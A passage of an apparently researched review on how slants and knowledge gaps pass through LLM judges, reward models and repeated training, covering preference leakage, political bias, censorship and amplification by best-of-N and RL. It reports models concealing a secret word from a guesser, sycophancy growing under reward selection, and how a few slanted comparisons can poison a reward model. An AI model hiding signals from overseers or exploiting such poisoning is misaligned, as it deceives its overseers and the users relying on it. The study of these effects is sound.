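Telling a model to expect deliberate silence can help. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while avoiding anything associated with a secret word, and a guesser had to pick the secret from two words. For Claude Opus 4.6, the guesser was right only 25 percent of the time, because the stories steered away from the secret. When the guesser was told to look for conspicuous absences, accuracy rose to 59.5 percent. For Grok 4 it rose from 30.3 to 69.8 percent, but for the other four models it stayed below the 50 percent expected from chance.

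### Judges that favour related models

Style has more influence when the judge is related to the teacher that wrote the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of relation in *Preference Leakage*: the judge and teacher can be the same model, one can descend from the other through training, or both can belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate student model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against one another. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers in the comparison. For example, a student that wins 60 percent of the time under its own teacher and 40 percent under the other averages 50 percent, so its score is 20 percent,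 because 60 is 20 percent more than 50. The published score is the average of the two students' scores.

The size of the bias depended on the relation. These figures are for students based on Mistral-7B:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher descended from judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher descended from judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
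| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The first figure is for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, so using one model as both teacher and judge doesn't always produce a bias.

The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which student had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The judges therefore seem to have rewarded familiar writing styles without recognising which student had written the answers.

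Li and colleagues measured general preference, not knowledge gaps. But if a developer uses one model as both teacher and judge, the student may learn the teacher's gap and then be graded by a model that has the same gap and scores the student's style favorably. A high score from that judge would be weak evidence about whether the student had inherited the gap.

Judges can also favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Li and colleagues compared this with bias towards related students, using a public leaderboard on which GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 ranked itself one place higher than people did on another leaderboard, and ranked three related students an average of 1.33 places higher. The comparison covers only four models, and the leaderboards may differ in other ways. The human-written references in *No Free Labels* reduced self-preference, according to OwnYourAI.

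### What the graded model learns

Most of these experiments measured a judge's verdicts without training a model on them. They don't directly show that a model trained on those verdicts would learn the judge's mistakes, but that is a fairly safe inference when the mistakes consistently favour one kind of answer. Training can even enlarge a small preference. Two experiments did train models on feedback or answer keys from other models.

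In one test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between pairs of answers, then trained students directly on the choices. These students had a leakage score of 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for students that copied the models' answers. A judge's general taste can therefore pass to a student through the judge's choices alone, though in this test much less passed that way than through copied answers.

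In the other experiment, which concerns omissions, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used answer keys written by language models to reward a policy (*Judging Is Not Enumerating*). One task required applying a mechanical rule, such as finding every word in a list that contains a double letter. The model-written key contained 93 percent of the right answers, and the policy trained with it was 1.9 points less accurate than one trained with a complete key. In a synonym task, where the keys omitted much more, the gap was 18.5 points. The policy trained with the model's key did worse in all six paired runs of each task.

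Omissions may not explain all of these losses, because the keys also contained some wrong answers. The synonym figure also depends on a dictionary database that omits some synonyms. But the experiment shows that an incomplete reference can make a policy worse, and other models may not catch the problem when they review the reference. After correction for false alarms, the reviewers detected 30 percent of planted wrong entries and 9 percent of planted omissions. The rate for omissions might be no better than zero.

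Neither experiment used a judge with a deliberate gap. A more direct test would train two copies of one policy, one with a censored judge and the other with an uncensored version of the same judge. Comparing the two policies' answers on the censored subject would show how much of the gap passed through the judge's preferences.

### Would a panel of judges help?

A panel of judges helps most against a gap that only one developer created. If one judge of three prefers official lines about Taiwan and the other two prefer accurate answers, a majority vote removes its influence. If three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of answers, their majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20 percent of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

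The four judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment came from three companies, but an incomplete record affected them all. The published counts imply that a panel requiring three of the four to object would have caught at most one of the 24 outdated citations with the record, and at least 15 without it. Adding judges can't make up for a faulty record if they all rely on it.

Judges built by different companies also often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their designs with a Gemini model, and it too did much better on added or altered facts (95 and 96 percent) than on omissions (55 and 68 percent). Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less, because averaging reduces random variation but leaves a consistent error unchanged, as Feng, Zhang and Chen point out.

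Close agreement can also give a false impression of reliability. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai law essay that failed to cite the decisive provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noted the omission and gave the essay 5.5, 6 and 5.5, while three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. This is only one essay, but it shows that AI judges can agree on an essay that divides human experts.

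Developers can use human labels to correct a judge. Li and colleagues calibrated a judge on a separate set of examples, which cut one measure of its bias towards related students from 17.8 to 7.3. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

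Researchers can also test a judge for political slant. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score how evenly seven models treated different countries in identical legal scenarios. To check Claude, they had GLM-4.7, a model from another company, repeat the scoring. They also hid the country names from both judges in some cases, and had two people score 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. Both judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names changed the scores only slightly. Hiding names works when they don't affect the correct answer, but a judge can't grade an account of the Tiananmen protests without knowing where they happened.

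## Where does a reward model's slant come from, and does more preference data remove it?

A reward model gets part of its slant from the language model it is built from. General preference data can weaken this inherited slant, but the amount needed varies between models. One pair of reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons. A small set of comparisons about the disputed value can have a much larger effect.

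To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a trained language model, replaces the layer that gives every token a probability with one that gives a single score, and then trains the result on comparisons. The model starts this training with what it learned earlier still in its weights. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that remains afterward.

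### Scoring every word

A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can test every one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

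Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same comparisons, but the one based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

The 2026 study measured this difference with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It used the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The words came from a psychological dictionary that sorts them into agency, or individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, or relationships (love, family, friendship).

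When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were not just scoring certain words highly whatever the question. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, was 0.40 to 0.43, which researchers usually call small to medium.

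On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Llama-based models included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), so their lean toward agency was only relative to the Gemma-based models, for which the figures were 5 and 0.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a preference for the words more than for the values.

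### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

To find out whether the difference predates reward training, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. They used the formula for ideal reward training, which gives a policy's new probabilities from its old ones and the reward. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = b · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + b · ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the ranking of answers depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The formula applies even if neither model was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, it gives what is called an implicit reward, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

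The plain log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, so the log-ratio is 1.6. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million gets 13.8, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

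Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. In the example, "freedom" now scores 0.48 and the meaningless token scores about 0.000007. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words ranked at the top of the list.

"Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark, among the 85,517 tokens shared by the smallest Gemma 2 model and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

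Meta and Google had already trained these models as assistants. But the pretrained versions of the two small models also differed on agency and communion, so the slant was there before the models were trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't identify which text caused it, and nothing suggests that either company intended the difference. A deliberate slant in a base model could presumably reach a reward model in the same way.

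### Training on identical comparisons

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons from the company Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words like "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words like "families", but it levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

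In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close it. This is hard to reconcile with the Skywork run, which used 16 comparisons per step and levelled off after about 51,000. It had not yet finished its first pass through the data, so the comparisons that followed were new, but they had little effect. Training updates often get smaller towards the end of a run, which may be why longer runs narrow the gap further before levelling off.

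The 100,000 figure also doesn't hold for other models. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Training on the Skywork data did not narrow its gap with the other two, and if anything widened it. The gap remained after 106,000 comparisons.

A large gap also remained between two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preference comparisons. Those models keep the base model's original layer for predicting text, and their training includes a penalty that preserves their ability to write. The penalty might also preserve the base model's values, but nobody has checked by training the same pair without it.

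The results concern one-word answers, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers optimised for high scores by a search program. The controlled runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and covered only agency and communion. Most importantly, nobody trained a policy on these rewards, so it is unknown how much a preference for the word "Freedom" would change advice about, say, caring for an elderly parent.

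In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed policies through training. They combined two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods, and tested how each policy balanced honesty against kindness when, for example, someone asked about a bad cake. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted the policies, but those that started from Qwen still differed from those that started from Llama. All the runs that used a reward model used the same one, so this difference shows the influence of the policy's starting model. A developer who builds the policy and the reward model from the same base may therefore introduce the same slant twice.

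### What the comparisons are about

A reward model learns about a value from a comparison only if the two answers differ on that value. If both answers to a question about immigration are equally sympathetic to immigrants, the labeller's choice depends on accuracy, clarity or length. A reward model could train on 100,000 such choices and still learn almost nothing about labellers' views on immigration.

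Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets took nearly identical stances on disputed topics. Reward training on one popular dataset raised a policy's probability of taking a supportive stance by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change. The researchers call these changes minimal, which seems to understate the one on climate change. Preference training did reshape the policies' values on a dataset whose paired answers clearly disagreed.

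Puri and Prakash (2026) show in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that a targeted dataset needs few comparisons to have an effect. They took two leading reward models that Skywork had trained on 26 million comparisons and trained them further on 1,000. In each new comparison, the preferred answer gave harmful medical or financial advice and the rejected answer gave sound advice.

Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in the test set. In seven other fields, such as law and home safety, it preferred harmful advice 86 percent of the time after training on medicine and 97 percent after training on finance. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 5 points. A version trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers preferred harmful advice in 9.5 percent of cases, so the content of the comparisons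 caused most of the change. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, where the two harmful versions preferred the harmful answer 17 and 37 percent of the time.

Nobody has tried to remove the gap between Llama and Gemma with 1,000 comparisons about freedom and love, and a preference for agency differs from a preference for harmful advice. But the Bradley-Terry model gives a reason to think it could work. If labellers choose each side of a question equally often, the best-fitting reward difference between the sides is zero, whatever the base model preferred. A base model's slant should therefore survive mainly where the comparisons don't test it, or where training keeps the reward model close to its starting point.

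But targeted data can overcorrect. Older reward models often favoured long answers, so developers curated their data to prevent this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that several newer models penalise long answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. They also warn that biases in preference data are correlated, so correcting one may redirect the slant instead of removing it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the same argument.

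Preference data can also introduce a slant. In their 2025 token search, Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave very low scores to words for some groups of people, including Black and Jewish people. The researchers suggest this may be a side effect of training against harmful content, in which such words often appear in insults.

A generally better reward model doesn't necessarily have less slant. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores on the original RewardBench with social bias in 24 models. Models with higher scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37). An average over all the categories can hide this because opposite slants cancel out.

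### Political slant

Researchers found political slant in reward models before anyone traced a slant to the base model. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

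Human labellers might have caused the slant, so the team trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts and three sizes of Pythia, an open language model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly. The researchers had removed the little political content they found in the data, so it could not explain the result. Writing style probably explains little of the slant, because a simple model based on short word sequences showed a similar one on only one of the four datasets.

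Fulay and colleagues did not identify the source of the slant. Pretraining is a plausible source, since a base model may have learned that scientific claims and left-leaning positions on climate often appear together. But they cite earlier research in which base models leaned right and moved left only after fine-tuning. If that holds for Pythia, the reward models did not simply copy their base model's opinions. Christian and colleagues name pretraining as a general source of reward model bias, but they did not test political statements. Repeating the truth experiment with the same facts and several base models would help identify where the slant comes from.

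A later study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared seven reward models with American survey answers. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but when demographic groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models agreed best with people from the South and people with less formal education, which a simple left-leaning slant would not predict. Instructions in the prompt did not correct the pattern. The similarity between models could come from pretraining or from preference data, because different base models learn from much of the same web text and developers reuse preference datasets.

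The political lean of finished language models also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models and found all of them closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most survey questions. Their answers moved to the right when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican.

A developer can also train against political slant directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a prompted judge places each answer on a five-point scale by comparing it with one left-wing and one right-wing answer. It scores helpfulness separately, so the policy can't get a high reward just by avoiding a conclusion.

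### Removing a slant from a policy

If a slanted reward model has already shaped a policy, the developer may try to correct the policy itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Among the answers that matched either party, the share matching Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent. The researchers then trained each copy further on new mixtures.

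Fine-tuning again on example answers could remove any of these preferences if somewhere between 40 and 60 percent of the answers were Democratic. When the data was balanced, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, left the copies' preferences close to where they had started. The most slanted copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to return to an even split.

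The formula for ideal training predicts this difference. Balanced comparisons give both sides the same reward, so the policy keeps its starting probabilities. If the policy starts out favouring one side 90 percent of the time, reaching an even split requires 90 percent of the comparisons to favour the other side when b = 1, or 75 percent when b = 0.5. Fine-tuning on examples has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it moves the policy towards the mixture in the data.

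A third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards. Some strongly slanted copies did not reach an even split with any mixture. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO has little to learn from when nearly all the sampled answers are the same.

A model can also keep an earlier preference that an even or reversed score doesn't show. The team took some models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training and trained them on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Republican after their first stage switched 83 percent of their Democratic answers, compared with 28 percent for models that had leaned Democratic from the start. The earlier lean came back quickly, much as unlearned knowledge does in a relearning test.

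These preferences also passed to other models. Liu and colleagues asked slanted Llama models 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics, then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on the answers. In every combination, students whose teachers had opposite slants differed in the expected direction. Like Conmy's student, these students had not previously been trained as assistants, whereas CTGT's had.

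### Would missing knowledge behave like a slant?

A reward model built on a filtered base model would probably inherit its gaps in knowledge, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. Preference data would be a poor way to fill those gaps. A slant can shift across subjects at once, as when 1,000 comparisons about medicine changed a reward model's judgements about law. But knowledge consists of many separate facts, and a comparison that shows the correct dose of one drug doesn't teach the dose of another. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained also resisted relearning the removed material, even when trained on far more text than a typical preference dataset would contain on any one subject.

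A reward model that lacked the facts on a subject would have to score answers by other features, probably including confidence, rather than favour one side. Fein and colleagues added phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and found that all five of their reward models scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Missing knowledge in a reward model could therefore lead to a slant towards confident claims, and a policy trained on its scores might learn to invent answers on the missing subject.

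A different reward design could have the opposite effect. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes sampling a base model's claims about a question, keeping those that an outside source supports, and training a truthfulness reward model on them. This is meant to discourage claims beyond what the base model reliably knows. If a developer had filtered a subject from that base model, the reward would train the policy to say little about it, even if the policy had since learned some facts about it.

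Withheld knowledge may behave more like a slant, because withholding it already involves preferring one kind of answer to another. Alibaba's Qwen models are the obvious ones to test, since they often deny facts about Tiananmen and developers have built public reward models on them. Researchers could test whether the censorship carries over by having a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model, both trained on the same comparisons, score honest and evasive answers about Tiananmen.

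When a reward system lacks facts, giving it access to an outside source may work better than collecting more preference data. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines an ordinary reward model's score with a separate factual check. By default, the check relies on a language model's own knowledge, which could have the same gap, but it can use a search engine instead.

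## When does training make a slant larger than it was in its source?

A slant can grow when slanted answers earn even slightly more reward and training does little to hold the model near its starting point. It can also grow when a developer keeps training the same model to prefer its own recent answers. Training a model to copy a slanted model's answers usually preserves the slant or weakens it, even over many rounds.

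### How a mild preference becomes a large one

Suppose a judge, for whatever reason, prefers an informative answer to an evasive one 40 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405. If a policy starts by giving the two answers equally often, ideal training brings it to these odds:

informative : evasive = exp(−0.405 / b) = (0.4 / 0.6)^(1/b)

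With b = 0.1, the power is 10, and the odds come to 0.017. The policy now gives the informative answer 1.7 percent of the time, although the judge still prefers it in four comparisons out of ten. The result depends heavily on b, the weight of the KL penalty:

| b | Informative answers after ideal training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.9% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 1.9 |
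| 0.1 | 1.7% | 4.8 |

So any b below 1 amplifies the judge's slant from an even start. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that each equal step in reward multiplies the odds by the same factor, so small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. They note that the ideal policy effectively has only one answer left at a weight of 0.001.

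The size of the change also depends on the starting policy. If that policy gives the informative answer 99.9 percent of the time, the same judge and b = 0.1 lower the rate only to 94.5 percent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that the change shrinks towards zero as the starting policy gets closer to always giving one kind of answer.

Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy. Developers run a limited number of steps, and as informative answers become rarer, training has fewer of them to penalise. The judge may also reward accuracy or detail, which would favour the informative answer. Developers also have a reason to stop early. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts work by Gao and colleagues, who found that pushing a policy too hard towards an imperfect reward can make its answers worse.

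Stronger training can reverse the direction of a change. Suppose every informative answer earns a reward of 0.1, while 99 percent of evasive answers earn 0 and the other 1 percent earn 1. Informative answers earn more on average, and with b = 1 an evenly split policy becomes 52 percent informative. Under stronger training, with b = 0.1, the same policy becomes only about 1 percent informative, because it mostly gives the rare evasive answers that earn 1. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in general, so a developer who compares only average rewards could predict the wrong outcome.

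### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, can enlarge a slant without any further training. If 20 percent of answers have the slant and the reward model always scores them above the rest, an unslanted answer is kept only when all N answers lack the slant. For N = 16, the chance of that is 0.8^16, or about 3 percent, so the slant appears in about 97 percent of the selected answers.

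Preferences are rarely so one-sided. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for best-of-N, which doesn't rely on ideal training. The formula implies that a slant grows if slanted answers are more common near the top of the reward ranking than they are overall, and shrinks if they are less common there.

Researchers tested this on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, made sycophancy more common as N grew. On the rest, it made sycophancy less common. The same reward model can therefore increase a slant on some questions and reduce it on others.

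### When the better answers carry the slant

A slant can also grow when the judge prefers answers without it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used a starting model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became one comparison for training a reward model.

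In 41.21 percent of GPT-4.1's comparisons, only the winning answer contained the word "AI", while in 0.12 percent only the losing answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, with 36.05 percent and 1.31 percent respectively. But when GPT-4.1 compared two answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time.

A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" along with quality. In new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer containing "AI" higher 76.9 percent of the time. It had learned this from the choices of a judge with the opposite slant.

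Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the share of test answers containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00. DPO had the same effect. Best-of-16 raised the share from 0.20 to only 0.60, well below the 0.97 in the simple calculation, partly because the starting model used the word much more on some prompts than on others, and drawing more answers does little on prompts where the word hardly ever appears.

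The team also tested a model that used the word about equally often on all prompts. Its results came much closer to the calculation:

| Answers drawn | Share with the word if always preferred | Share measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 97.2% |

Nine other slants grew under best-of-N, including sexism, praise of military strength and promotion of Tesla. These experiments show how far a slant can grow under favourable conditions, because Hahm and colleagues deliberately tied the slant to quality in the starting model and used a KL weight of only 0.001 in reinforcement learning.

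### Clean models trained on slanted comparisons

A developer is more likely to have an ordinary model and a preference dataset with a hidden slant. Hahm and colleagues tested this case with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary conversations. To check that these models didn't already link the word to quality, they selected answers with an outside reward model that doesn't favour the word. Choosing from 16 answers instead of 4 made the word slightly rarer for both models.

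They then built reward models from the two clean models, trained them on the slanted comparisons, and ran reinforcement learning. At the point in training where answers were best, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 percent for Qwen and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent for Llama. So slanted preference data alone can enlarge a slant, though the increase was far smaller than in the model built to have one.

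The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. If the team used its usual 500 test prompts, Llama's rise amounts to 20 answers, which could be chance. Qwen's slant was only slightly larger than its source's, and Llama's was smaller. The model that wrote the compared answers had used the word in 19.4 percent of its own test answers, which gives a transfer ratio of about 1.2 for Qwen and 0.5 for Llama.

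Hahm and colleagues mixed slanted comparisons into an ordinary human preference dataset, trained reward models on the mixtures and used those models to select answers by best-of-N. The word became more common once slanted comparisons made up just 5 percent of the data, and the increase was about as large as with the original slanted dataset. They did not repeat this test with reinforcement learning.

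A small share of comparisons can have this much influence because most of the others don't test the word, so they don't offset the slant. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comparisons favour the word, and that in 300 others only one answer happens to contain it, and that answer wins half the time. Answers with the word then win 650 of the 800 comparisons that test it, or 81 percent.

A deliberate gap could enter a reward model the same way. Suppose a developer collects answers from a strong censored model and a weaker uncensored one, then asks judges to compare them. The judges may prefer the censored model's answers because they are clearer and better organised. If those answers also always omit the same events, the reward model may learn to favour the omission, even though no judge wanted it.

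### What the remedies cost

Hahm and colleagues returned to their slanted starting model to try three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM tries to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. RRM adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts, so that irrelevant features appear more evenly among winners and losers. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 0.5 would mean no improvement:

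| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the word | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

InfoRM and RRM limited the slant, but they also gave up most of the improvement in quality. Under best-of-N, none of the three helped.

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on answers from the newly trained policy and then start reinforcement learning again. The slant still grew quickly in the second and third rounds, and its growth slowed substantially only in the fifth. By then the word appeared in both answers in 64.52 percent of comparisons, up from 3.12 percent at first, so fewer comparisons rewarded it. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

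Switching to an unslanted reward model didn't prevent the increase either. Four public reward models all preferred answers without the word when the content was similar, but best-of-N still made the word more common because the starting model's better answers contained it.

The tradeoff is probably harsher here than in most real datasets, since this model rarely wrote a good answer without the word. When Hahm and colleagues used a model whose slanted and unslanted answers were about equally good, best-of-16 did not increase the slant. When the slanted answers were slightly better, the slant rose from 11.0 to 33.2 percent. A developer who can get good answers without the slant, perhaps by rewriting the slanted ones, might avoid much of the tradeoff.

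Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of each answer that shows the unwanted behaviour. They prove that the right penalty stops the behaviour from growing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the example of the judge with a 40 percent preference, the penalty would be 0.405 for each evasive answer. But the developer has to detect the behaviour reliably. They warn that selective framing is hard to detect. Omissions would be at least as hard to detect as selective framing.

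### Training on earlier models' answers

A small change could also build up if each new model learns from the last one's output. Cognitive scientists study such chains of learners, under the name iterated learning, mostly to explain how languages change. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recounts Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 proof that if the learners reason by Bayes' rule, the chain converges to their prior, the beliefs they held before they saw any examples.

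*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analysed learners that always adopt the explanation they find most probable. Suppose each learner initially gives one view a 60 percent probability and another 40 percent. In the 2007 result, the chain ends up expressing the first view 60 percent of the time. In the 2024 analysis, it eventually expresses only one view, most likely the first.

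In both versions, the belief the learners share at the start survives, whatever the first teacher taught. If a censored teacher begins a chain of students that all start from the same base model, its influence should fade if that model is uncensored, but the censorship should persist or grow if the model is censored too.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory by having a language model invent acronyms from examples it had written in the previous round. Half of the first 20 acronyms were common words. By the end, 96 percent were, which fits language models' tendency to prefer common words. When a filter passed on only uncommon words, the share stayed at 50 percent.

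Llama 2's answers grew steadily longer over repeated rounds of DPO in which another model chose the more helpful answers. Telling that model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a stronger instruction made the answers less helpful.

### Feedback loops and model collapse

Machine learning researchers had raised similar concerns. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) dealt with models that amplify biases in the datasets they help create. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' output lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually produce degenerate text.

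Whether training enlarges a slant depends largely on whether developers keep real data in the training mixture. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for a simple statistical model in which synthetic data replace real data in every generation, and argues that even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

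These results needn't conflict, because researchers use "model collapse" for two different kinds of failure. Real data can keep a model's errors from growing without limit, while synthetic data still prevent it from improving as the dataset grows.

A slant can grow even when overall error is kept under control. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which political bias grew over successive rounds even though they had controlled collapse. Gaps between skills can also widen. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) notes that keeping real data alongside accumulated synthetic data can limit a model's overall error. But in its experiment, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic data improved at mathematical skills it already had and got worse at those it had barely learned.

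A slant may also grow before general ability falls. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured how evenly models recognised the professions of men and women from short biographies. The gap between the sexes stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points over repeated training on human text, but with synthetic text it generally grew, reaching about 14 to 20 points, before scores on the MMLU knowledge test dropped significantly.

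### Does copying a slant make it grow?

The broadest test of repeated training had more reassuring results. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's stock. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on text written by the previous round's model. They counted a trait as amplified if a later model scored at least 15 points higher on it, out of 100, than the first model with the trait.

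Most traits stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. When they answered users' questions, amplification was also rare and easily disrupted. One run that started from 24 examples amplified superstitious optimism, but with 26 examples the trait almost vanished by the sixth round. Changing only the random choices in later rounds removed the amplification in all ten repeats of one such run and in five of ten repeats of a run that had amplified sycophancy.

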